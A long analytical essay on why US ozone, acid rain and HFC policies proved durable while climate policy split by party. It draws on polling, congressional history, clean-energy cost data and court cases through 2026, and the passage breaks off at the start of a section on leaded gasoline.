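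The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 senators if all vote, to approve a treaty. It doesn't specify how the country can leave one, and presidents have claimed the power to do so alone. George W. Bush used that power in 2002 to withdraw from a treaty limiting missile defences that the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2.

Rejoining the Paris Agreement may be harder this time, because only members of the 1992 convention can belong to it, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's original consent to the convention would still be valid or the Senate would have to vote again.

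### Why a law is harder to undo

If a president withdrew the United States from the Montreal Protocol, companies would still have to obey its limits, because Congress wrote them into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Repealing those limits would take a majority in both houses, the president's signature, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The act also requires the EPA to update American phase-out schedules when the treaty's members tighten theirs.

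HFC policy since 2025 shows the strength and limits of this protection. The AIM Act requires the EPA to reduce the total supply of HFCs on a fixed schedule. It also allows the agency to restrict particular uses, such as supermarket refrigeration, but gives it much more choice about how strict to be. The Trump administration has relaxed the restrictions on particular uses.

The limits apply to a refrigerant's global warming potential, which is the warming a tonne of it causes compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. A 2023 rule would have limited new supermarket systems to refrigerants with a value of at most 150 or 300, depending on the equipment. In May 2026 the EPA raised the limit to 1,400 until 2032, when the old limits return. The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) says the change will keep costs down and that the agency is still meeting all its duties under the AIM Act.

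The schedule for total supply did not change. It requires a 40% cut through 2028 and deeper cuts in 2029 and 2036, according to the trade publication Refindustry. Resnick reports in *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* that the EPA expects its changes to add 68.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2050. That total is about 1% of annual US emissions.

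The law has also survived a court challenge. A refrigerant company argued that Congress had given the EPA too much power over the HFC market, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, Kurt (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*.

Supermarket chains supported the delay, but many companies that make and sell cooling equipment opposed it. Their associations argued in HPAC's *AHRI* (2026) that the delay undermined investments manufacturers had already made. One of these associations, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, is DuPont's old CFC lobby, renamed.

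Distributors and contractors sued in June, arguing that the EPA was raising demand for HFCs while the law reduced supply. Several states and environmental groups have also sued. On the other side, Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is suing because it thinks the EPA did not relax the rules enough, according to *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026).

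## Why did ozone policy stay bipartisan while United States climate policy split by party?

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which wrote the Montreal Protocol's limits into American law, passed the House 401 to 25, and 89 senators supported them. Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, cosponsored the bill in the House. In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, tossed a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, describes both events in a review of research on how Americans came to divide by party over climate change.

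### How far apart the parties have moved

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often their votes match its positions. The scores below come from Environmental Health News (2021) for 1980, Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says* for 2016 and the League's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025*. The polls come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) and Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), which reports another question from the Pew survey.

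| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average House voting score, 1980 | 54 | 37 | 17 |
| Average House voting score, 2016 | 94 | 5 | 89 |
| Average score of House party leaders, 2025 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Say human activity causes warming, 2001 (Gallup) | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Say human activity causes warming, 2026 (Gallup) | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Say human activity causes warming, 2026 (Pew) | 75% | 21% | 54 |
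| Want more federal action on climate, 2026 (Pew) | 87% | 31% | 56 |

The voting scores exaggerate the disagreement. The League leaves out nearly all votes on which the parties agreed, and its list for 2025 included votes on presidential nominees and voting rules. Pew's figures are lower than Gallup's partly because Pew also lets people answer that they are unsure or see no solid evidence of warming. Many Republicans accept that the planet is warming but not that people are the main cause. In a Muhlenberg College poll in fall 2025, 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of warming.

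Gallup's question about the cause of warming goes back only to 2001. The best guide to earlier opinion is the General Social Survey, which since 1973 has included a question on whether the government spends too little on the environment. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, finds that Democrats were more supportive of spending from the start and that the gap has grown since. Guber reports that the sociologist Aaron McCright and his colleagues, using the same survey, found a significant gap only from the early 1990s. By either account, Democratic and Republican voters were much closer together when Congress dealt with ozone than they are now.

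The parties in Congress moved apart gradually from the late 1970s. Geography may have contributed, as the South became Republican and coal and oil districts went with it, but it does not seem to have been the main cause. Karol looked at states that had one senator from each party and found that the gap between the two grew about as wide as the gap in the Senate as a whole. If geography were the main cause, those senators should have stayed fairly close, because they had the same voters.

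### The ozone dispute inside the Reagan administration

In the spring of 1987, American negotiators were asking other countries for deep cuts in CFCs while their own government was still arguing about whether to support them. The Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese, met on 20 May to settle the matter but failed to resolve "deep agency divisions", according to a confidential State Department memo, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987).

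Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, disliked regulation. He suggested that the government instead encourage people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*. Environmentalists and other officials ridiculed the suggestion when it reached the newspapers. Hodel then said it was only one of several options, Time's *Environment* reported.

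The State Department decided to take the dispute past the council to the president if necessary. In *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, a memo of 29 May, Negroponte (1987) advised Secretary of State George Shultz to propose this in a letter to Meese. Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA, and sent the council his instructions on 25 June, less than three months before the Montreal Protocol was signed. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), based on declassified records, credits Shultz with an especially important role.

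The officials on both sides of this dispute served a Republican president. Once Reagan backed controls, Republican voters and senators heard the same position from their own leader as from Democrats. If Meese and Hodel had won, Democrats in Congress would probably have campaigned for controls against a Republican administration, and ozone might have become a party issue in 1987.

### The attempt to undo the phase-out in 1995

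Ozone came close to becoming a party issue eight years later. Republicans had won the House in 1994, and many of them wanted to reduce federal regulation. Tom DeLay, the majority whip, and John Doolittle of California introduced bills to slow or cancel the phaseout of CFC production, which was due to finish at the end of 1995, according to AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995). Down To Earth reported that Doolittle wanted to wait until 2000 because he thought the scientific evidence did not justify the earlier date.

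On 20 September a House science subcommittee held a hearing called "Stratospheric Ozone: Myths and Realities". A few weeks later Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists behind the 1974 hypothesis, shared the Nobel Prize, the Government Accountability Project notes. Arizona's legislature also passed a bill defending Freon, DuPont's brand of CFC refrigerant, and the governor blamed fears about ozone on "hokey science", according to Phoenix New Times' *Freon Easy*.

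None of this stopped the phase-out. The congressional bills faced several obstacles, any of which might have defeated them. They needed either the signature of President Clinton, a Democrat, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. They would have put the United States in breach of a treaty it had led in negotiating. They also came about three months before the deadline, when DuPont and its competitors had already built factories for the replacements and would have lost sales if customers could keep buying new CFCs.

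In November the same subcommittee, still chaired by Dana Rohrabacher, held a hearing on global warming. AIP's *Rohrabacher Challenges Implications of Global Warming* (1995) reported that he questioned the computer models and asked whether the science was certain enough to justify changing millions of lives. The politicians and their arguments were much the same as at the ozone hearing, but opponents of climate policy only had to prevent a binding limit, while opponents of ozone policy had to repeal a law that large companies had already adapted to. Doubts about the science were therefore much more useful to the opponents of climate policy.

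### Did voters follow their leaders?

On technical questions, people often rely on what political scientists call party cues, which are signals from politicians they trust. John Zaller argued in 1992 that the public's response is not very ideological when leaders of both parties agree, but when leaders disagree along party lines, the public divides too. On this account, ozone policy stayed bipartisan because voters heard no clear disagreement between the parties, and public opinion on climate should have split after the politicians did.

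The timing fits fairly well. Guber describes a study by Jon Krosnick and his colleagues, who polled Americans before and after the 1997 Kyoto conference. Overall opinion hardly changed, but Democrats and Republicans began to diverge as people followed the leaders they trusted. The effect was stronger among people who knew little about global warming.

Education now widens the divide. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree said warming was mostly due to human activity, compared with 63% of Democrats with a high school education or less. Among Republicans, the figure was about 20% at every level of education. A likelier explanation than a lack of information is that educated people know better where their party stands. If a lack of information caused the disagreement, education should bring Republicans closer to the scientists.

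Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied whose signals Republicans were responding to. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They used software to count party cues and other possible influences in news coverage, and checked whether the coverage or scepticism changed first. According to Big Think's summary of the results, scepticism among Republican voters rose after the news carried more messages from Democrats in favour of climate science. Changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages. Republicans seem to have reacted against Democrats at least as much as they followed their own leaders.

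This order of events makes it unlikely that politicians were merely responding to voters. But something else could have caused both changes. When Congress debates a climate bill, for example, Democrats talk about the climate more, and Republicans have a new reason to worry about what the bill would cost them. To address this, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, who read a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The cues led some participants to give more sceptical answers, but the experiment can't show how long this effect lasts. The participants were also not a representative sample, because they came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

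In an earlier study, Robert Brulle and his colleagues combined 74 polls from 2002 to 2010 and found that statements by Democrats in Congress raised public concern about climate change, while Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it. This seems to contradict the later result, but both can be true if Democratic messages worried Democrats and independents more than they put off Republicans.

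### Who influenced the leaders?

Studies of party cues explain why voters divided but not why Republican politicians turned against climate policy. One answer is that organised groups persuaded them to doubt the science. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a handful of scientists had obscured the truth on issues from tobacco smoke to global warming. McCright and the sociologist Riley Dunlap studied how conservatives in the 1990s attacked climate science as well as the cost of a treaty. According to Guber, researchers cautiously point to the end of the Cold War and the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio as turning points, after which conservative foundations and think tanks organised against international environmental rules.

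Merkley and Stecula doubt that this campaign explains public opinion. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they write that there is "relatively little evidence" that it directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. But the campaign could have influenced the public indirectly, through politicians. If a think tank convinces a senator who then appears on the news, an analysis of news coverage will record a party cue. By 2002, political consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters. So the evidence that voters respond to politicians doesn't show how much organised doubt influenced the politicians.

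Campaign money gave politicians another reason to take sides. Karol reports that oil and gas donors gave 62% of their contributions to Republicans in 1990 and coal donors gave 59%, and that both groups have since come to give overwhelmingly to Republicans. Environmental groups moved towards the Democrats, and the League of Conservation Voters has endorsed every Democratic candidate for president since 1980. Donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, so these figures don't show how far the money changed anyone's position. CFC producers had much less reason to fund a long campaign against regulation, since they could profit from the replacements.

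### Did Republicans object to the science or to the remedy?

People may deny a problem because they dislike the solution usually proposed for it. Campbell and Kay tested this idea in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In the main experiment, participants read about a solution to climate change and then said whether they thought the world would warm as much as scientists expected. When the solution was taxation or government regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed with the forecast. When it was new technology promoted through the free market, 55% did, according to IFLScience.

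Another of the studies measured opinion at the outset and found that 60% of Republicans agreed with climate science, compared with about 81% of Democrats, according to The NESS. The studies asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the prospect of regulation lowered Republican agreement more than the prospect of a free-market solution raised it. The fourth study found a similar bias among liberals, with supporters of gun control becoming more sceptical about evidence on crime when they disliked the solution it implied.

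No well-known replication has confirmed the size of the effect. In related experiments, researchers have often tried to win over conservatives by presenting climate change as a matter of health, national security or religious duty. Dunlap and his colleagues, in a review that Guber quotes, found that the effects were modest and rarely lasted beyond the survey.

Solution aversion fits Hodel, who disliked regulation and preferred that people wear sunglasses, but it does not fully explain the difference between ozone and climate policy. The remedy for ozone loss also required government regulation, as well as an international treaty, yet no Republican senator voted against the treaty. Limits on carbon dioxide would be a larger intervention because they would affect the price of most energy. Conservatives may object much more to a large intervention than to a small one, but Campbell and Kay's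 main comparison did not test this, since it varied the kind of remedy rather than its size.

### Was ozone simply settled earlier?

Timing helped ozone policy, because the party gap grew mostly after 1990, when the limits on CFCs were already law. The many Republican votes against the Kigali Amendment in 2022 suggest that a similar treaty might be harder to ratify today.

But timing cannot explain why Congress limited CFCs and sulphur in 1990 and not carbon dioxide, because the parties were equally far apart when it made both choices. A party split did not defeat Kyoto either, since no senator of either party voted against the 1997 resolution opposing that kind of treaty. American climate policy was already weak when both parties were reluctant to pay for it. Partisan sorting, in which opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership, better explains what happened afterwards, when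 one president joined the Paris Agreement and the next left it.

### Conservative parties in other countries

A 2015 Pew survey of 40 countries, which Guber cites, found that people on the right worried less about climate change than people on the left in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain. Australia had one of the deepest divides, and disagreement over climate policy helped bring down its conservative prime minister, Tony Abbott, that year. Britain's main parties largely agreed on climate policy between 2006 and 2010, but that agreement had weakened by 2016.

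Karol calls the Republican Party an outlier among conservative parties worldwide. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared several countries and found that only in the United States did interest in politics predict both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. Conservatives elsewhere also tend to dislike regulation, so that dislike alone can't explain why the American divide is so wide. Large fossil fuel industries may be part of the reason, since Australia and Canada have them too. The American party system may be another reason. In many countries environmentalists could form Green parties and win seats, but American elections give small parties little chance, so environmental groups allied themselves with the Democrats.

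Within the United States, the effects of leaders' signals, organised doubt and dislike of the remedy are hard to separate because all three came together around Kyoto. In a single week in 1997, a Republican voter could have heard a senator attack the treaty, read a think tank's criticism of the science and worried about fuel prices. Tesler found that conservatives who follow the news closely are more likely to doubt climate change, but that following the news makes no difference to their views on evolution. This rules out the simpler explanation that conservatives just distrust science. In a survey experiment, Tesler also found signs that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it.

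## Did falling clean-energy costs make climate policy durable?

When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, countries had no cheap way to replace much of their coal. Solar power cost many times as much as coal power, and electric cars were rare. By 2025, more than 90% of new large renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). If a lack of cheap substitutes kept climate policy weak, policy should have become stronger and more stable as prices fell.

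### How solar power became cheap

Many products get cheaper as companies gain experience making them. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright found that each time the total number ever made doubles, the cost falls by roughly the same percentage. This is called a learning curve, and Our World in Data puts the reduction for solar panels at 20% per doubling. At that rate, a $100 panel would cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten.

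Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024, but the early ones require very little production. If the world has one megawatt of solar panels, the first doubling takes one more megawatt and the tenth takes 512. A government that subsidises a technology early can therefore lower its cost a lot with few installations, even if each one is expensive.

Germany subsidised solar power on a large scale. A law passed in 2000 made grid companies buy it at a fixed price for 20 years. The first price was about €500 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times the average cost of solar power today, and customers paid for it through their electricity bills. Japan had been subsidising rooftop panels since the 1990s. Chinese companies, helped by cheap state loans and land, built factories to supply Europe. In 2011 China introduced its own guaranteed price for solar power, and it now has more than 90% of the world's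 solar manufacturing capacity.

Experience explains only part of the fall in cost. The world's solar capacity grew about sixtyfold between 2010 and 2025, or nearly six doublings. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, six would have cut them by 74%, but the cost of a complete installation fell by 88%. Dardour and colleagues attribute the most recent drop, of two thirds in panel prices over two years, mainly to Chinese manufacturers building so many factories that competition pushed prices close to the cost of production. Lower prices also lead people to install more panels, so causation runs in both directions.

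| Technology | Average cost in 2025 | Fall since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | $44 per megawatt-hour | 89% |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | 71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | 63% |
| Large batteries, installed | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | About 95% |
| Battery packs, all uses | $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage | 93% |

The figure for battery packs comes from BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), and the rest come from Dardour and colleagues. The power costs are a plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it produces. They leave out the cost of supplying power when the sun is down or the wind is still. At good sites, electricity from solar plants with enough batteries to be 95% reliable costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour.

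China's low prices also pull these averages down. In the United States, solar power costs nearly twice as much as in China, while power from a new gas plant costs only about $53 per megawatt-hour. American onshore wind, at $40, is still cheaper than gas, but clean power has less of a price advantage in the United States than the world averages suggest.

### What China and Europe did

China added 440 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, nearly two thirds of the world total. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that the country's carbon dioxide emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024. They fell 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Part of that fall came from an oil shortage after the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil tanker route. But the growth in solar, wind and nuclear generation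 was more than twice the growth in electricity demand, and in September electric vehicles made up 67% of passenger car sales.

None of this required a binding limit on China's emissions. China is also still approving new coal plants and building them at a near-record rate, although cheap clean power has reduced the number of hours the average plant runs each year.

The European Union has adopted the strongest new rule. In early 2026 it amended its climate law to require a 90% cut in net greenhouse gas emissions by 2040 compared with 1990, according to Linklaters' *EU* (2026). Net emissions are those left after subtracting the carbon that forests and other sinks absorb. The law already required a 55% cut by 2030. JURIST's *EU approves 90 percent emission reduction target for 2040* lists the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Poland and Hungary among the countries that opposed the new target, but they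 could not block it.

The EU's 2040 target is binding, but the European Commission will review progress every two years and may propose changing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament sets legal path to 90% emissions cut by 2040* (2026). The same package delayed a carbon price on heating and road fuel from 2027 to 2028. Falling costs probably made the 2040 target easier to accept, but they can't explain why Europe has binding limits at all, because it capped emissions from power plants and factories in 2005, when solar power was still very expensive.

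### The Inflation Reduction Act

The United States passed its largest climate law in August 2022, after most of the fall in clean-energy costs. The Inflation Reduction Act gave tax credits to companies that built wind and solar farms or made batteries and solar panels in the United States, and to people who bought electric cars. It set no limit on carbon dioxide. No Republican in Congress voted for it, and it passed the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie.

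Supporters hoped that the new industries would protect the law, because representatives of either party would not want to close factories in their own districts. By August 2024, Republican districts had received about 85% of the announced private investment and 68% of the expected jobs, according to E2, a business group that supports clean energy.

In 2025, Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and needed savings to help pay for tax cuts. That March, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. In July, the House voted 218 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut the credits back. Only two Republicans voted against it, mainly because of other parts of the bill, so at least 19 of the 21 signers voted for it.

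The US Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for wind and solar power were due to last into the 2030s. Under the 2025 budget law, projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. The credit for buying an electric car ended in September 2025.

Investment in a district may have affected what the bill contained, though it clearly did not decide how the district's member voted on the whole bill. The Senate gave wind and solar developers more time than the House wanted and dropped a proposed tax on some of their projects. Companies also kept most of the credits for making batteries and solar equipment, which support factory jobs, while buyers of electric cars lost theirs. Several Republican senators had asked for a gentler approach, so the beneficiaries seem to have had enough influence to save some of the credits.

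They could not save more partly because members had to vote on the energy credits together with tax cuts that nearly all Republicans wanted. Many of the factories had been announced but not built, so the jobs did not yet exist. The kind of policy also mattered. Cutting tax credits helps the government pay for something else, whereas repealing the limits on CFCs in 1995 would have saved it almost nothing.

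Worldwide investment in clean-technology factories has fallen by about half since 2023. Dardour and colleagues attribute the drop to the American rollback and to China's efforts to reduce its surplus of solar factories.

### The endangerment finding

Besides tax credits, American climate policy included regulation under the Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA limit a pollutant from vehicles once it finds that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare. The EPA made that finding for greenhouse gases in 2009, and its later limits on emissions from cars and power plants relied on it. The Trump administration rescinded the finding in February 2026.

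The first lawsuit followed within days, and dozens of states, cities, environmental groups and others joined the challenge over the next several weeks. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a lawyer who supports the repeal, quotes the challengers' objection to one of the EPA's arguments, that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile". They say the agency first based this argument on a draft report by a group of climate sceptics, then replaced the report in the final rule with an analysis the public had never seen. The argument relies on free-rider reasoning, similar to the EPA's reasoning about CFCs in 1980, and cheaper solar panels do not rebut it.

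By mid-August the court had still not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of climate policy. Meanwhile, the EPA has moved to repeal other limits on greenhouse gases. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* says the latest step lays the legal groundwork for giving up climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it.

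A future administration could make the finding again, but that would take years, and a later administration could undo it in the same way. Congress wrote the limits on CFCs into law, whereas the limits on carbon dioxide depended on a judgment by an agency whose leaders change with the president.

### Why fossil fuel use has not fallen

Wind and solar together added more to the world's energy supply in 2025 than any single fossil fuel did, but the world also used record amounts of coal, oil and gas, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the total, though that share overstates their importance because about two thirds of their energy is lost as heat.

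Clean energy can grow fast without reducing fossil fuel use if it starts from a small base. Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity and its demand rises by 3 units a year. Clean plants supply 20 units, and their output grows by 10% a year. In the first year they add 2 units, so fossil plants must produce 1 unit more. Clean plants don't add more than 3 units until the sixth year, when fossil generation begins to fall.

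Clean power may have just begun growing fast enough to reduce the world's fossil-fuel generation. Ember, a think tank that supports clean energy, found in its *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) that clean generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours in 2025 while demand grew by 849. Fossil generation therefore fell by 38 terawatt-hours, or 0.2%. It fell in China and India in the same year for the first time this century. In *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*, Lempriere (2026) reports Ember's argument that earlier declines came from economic crises and similar shocks, whereas this one came from the growth of clean power.

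A fall of 0.2% in one year is weak evidence of a lasting change. Strong hydropower and unusually slow growth in demand also contributed to India's decline. More recent figures do support Ember. Carbon Brief's *India’s power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026) reports that emissions from India's power plants were no higher in the first half of 2026 than two years earlier. But India's total fossil emissions are on course to rise 4.4% this year.

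Electricity is only about 22% of the energy that people and companies use directly. Most of the rest comes from fuel burned in vehicles, boilers and factories, and many countries have barely begun to replace it. Electric vehicles reduced oil use by 1.8 million barrels a day in 2025, less than 2% of world consumption.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% in 2026 (uncertainty range: a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise). Much of the expected fall comes from the oil shock, and coal emissions are still rising. The project's researchers estimate that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. This helps explain why total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, grew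 by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before, but it is not yet enough for a lasting decline.

### What low prices left to politics

Low prices have made clean power the usual choice for new plants in much of the world, even where governments do little to require it. They have also limited the damage from policies hostile to clean power. *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), from ETC, a coalition that promotes clean energy, concludes that American federal action has kept the transition from accelerating but has not stopped it entirely.

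Closing a coal plant is a harder decision than choosing what to build next. A new solar farm has to recover its construction costs, while the owner of an old coal plant has already paid for construction and can keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the fuel and upkeep. In China, Germany and Britain, new wind farms with batteries can now supply electricity for less than those running costs. But closing the plant still leaves its owner with a loss and its workers without jobs, and someone has to decide who pays for that.

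Governments also affect the cost of clean power. Wind and solar farms need no fuel, so most of their cost comes at the start and is paid with borrowed money. Investors demand about twice the return from a project that sells at market prices as from one with a long-term contract. In 2025, solar installations became about 6% cheaper, but the average cost of solar power did not fall, mainly because financing became more expensive. A government that keeps changing its policy can make clean power more expensive by making investors less certain of their income.

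Cheap substitutes do not produce durable policy by themselves. Europe adopted binding limits before clean energy was cheap, and the United States abandoned much of its climate policy after clean energy had become cheap. Low prices may still make strict policy easier to adopt and keep. Europe's 2040 target fits that weaker claim, but the target's durability is untested because no government hostile to it has yet had the votes to repeal it.

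## Do acid rain and leaded gasoline fit the same explanations?

Explanations of why some environmental policies last are usually based on a comparison of ozone with climate change. An explanation designed to fit those two cases needs to be tested on others. The American rules on sulphur and lead have lasted for decades, although powerful industries fought them and no treaty required them.

### How sulphur dioxide became acid rain

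Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, from sulphur in the coal, and nitrogen oxides. In the air, these gases turn into sulphuric acid and nitric acid, which fall in rain, snow or dry particles.

An earlier clean-air policy had made this worse. In the 1970s the government limited pollution in the air around each plant, and utilities responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the chimneys cleaned the local air by releasing the sulphur so high that it fell tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

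States then disagreed about who should pay. Power plants in the Midwest burned high-sulphur coal from nearby mines, and the acid fell on lakes in New York and New England. Strict limits would raise electricity bills in Ohio, and miners would lose their jobs if utilities bought cleaner coal elsewhere. States that had little to do with the problem objected to sharing the cost. The Reagan administration wanted more research first. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate's Democrats until the end of 1988, kept acid rain bills from reaching a vote.

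Byrd's successor, George Mitchell, was also a Democrat but came from Maine, which is downwind. The new president, George H. W. Bush, had promised during his campaign to act on acid rain. The Clean Air Act amendments then passed easily in 1990. In each chamber's first vote, 87% of Republicans and more than 90% of Democrats supported them.

### The cap and the permits

The law aimed to cut yearly sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000 it capped nearly all fossil-fuel power plants at a combined 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 emissions.

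The government gave plants free one-ton permits, which they could use, sell or save. A plant without enough permits had to pay a $2,000 fine for each extra ton. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and nearly every plant complied.

Trading lowers the cost because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. Suppose two plants each emit 10 tons of sulphur and receive permits for 5. The first can cut its emissions for $100 a ton by changing its coal, while the second needs equipment that brings its cost to $500 for each ton cut. If each cuts 5 tons, they spend $3,000 altogether. If the first plant cuts all 10 of its tons and sells its permits to the second, the air is just as clean and the total cost is $1,000. Any permit price between $100 and $500 a ton leaves both plants better off.

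Free permits also helped end the political deadlock. Congress could give more of them to states that stood to lose without changing total emissions. Congress also encouraged plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, so they could keep burning high-sulphur coal.

### Why the permits were so cheap

Around 1990, forecasters commonly expected permits to cost several hundred dollars a ton. Congress had the EPA reserve some for sale at $1,500 a ton. For most of the programme's first decade, the actual price was fairly stable and usually below $200.

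Cheaper rail freight was part of the reason. Between 1976 and 1980 Congress passed laws that let railways set their own rates. The average cost of shipping coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. This coal is low in sulphur and cheaper to mine than coal from the other main American deposits. Utilities also found cheap ways to adapt their boilers to burn it. Emissions at plants covered by the programme fell from 1985 to 1993, before the limits applied.

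In the first phase, units that mainly switched to low-sulphur coal or blended it with other coal made 59% of the cuts, and units with scrubbers made 28%. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that about a third of the early reduction came from rail deregulation and two thirds from the programme. Cheap rail freight would have lowered the cost of almost any sulphur policy, so trading was not responsible for all of the saving. But a rule requiring scrubbers everywhere would have stopped utilities from using cheap coal to comply. Estimates of the saving compared with conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%, depending partly on which alternative the researchers used for comparison.

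Congress did not know that the acid rain programme's benefits would far exceed its costs, and some studies at the time predicted that the two would be roughly equal. Schmalensee and Stavins give later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against $0.5 billion to $2 billion in costs. More than 95% of those benefits come from people breathing in fewer fine sulphate particles. Researchers established the danger of these particles mostly after 1990, and the programme was not designed to prevent it. Lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than expected.

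### How permit trading collapsed

The 1990 law did not let the EPA tighten the cap when the evidence on fine particles arrived. Members of the Montreal Protocol could vote to bring deadlines forward, but the EPA needed a new law or another legal route.

President George W. Bush proposed a law with a much lower cap, but it failed in Congress in March 2005. Two months later the EPA issued a rule with the same purpose. Because companies could use saved permits under the new rule, the permit price rose above $1,200 that year. North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. In July 2008 a federal court struck the rule down, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The court said the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from spoiling its neighbours' air, which unlimited trading could not guarantee. A replacement rule in 2011 restricted trade between states. By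 2012 a federal permit sold for $0.56.

Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions kept falling anyway. They were 15.9 million tons in 1990, 10.2 million in 2004 and 5.1 million in 2010. By 2024 they were about 597,000 tons, according to SEJ's *Air Pollution Spikes As Trump Doubles Down On Coal Power*, a summary of an E&E News report. The original cap can't explain the later decline, because emissions had already dropped below it. Other pollution rules and the replacement of coal plants by cheaper gas are more likely causes.

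In 2025, as the Trump administration promoted coal, emissions rose by 18% to 705,000 tons. They rose by 24% at coal plants that the president had exempted from stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, according to an environmental group's analysis reported in SEJ's *Power Plant Pollution Rose Last Year, Green Group Analysis Finds*. The 1990 cap did not prevent this because it is more than 12 times what plants now emit. The cap is still law, and the fine for exceeding a plant's permits is about $5,200 a ton in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025).

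### Why lead stayed in gasoline for fifty years

Tetraethyl lead is a fuel additive that prevents engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. General Motors began selling the additive in 1922 and formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey two years later to market it. Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, helped invent both tetraethyl lead and CFCs.

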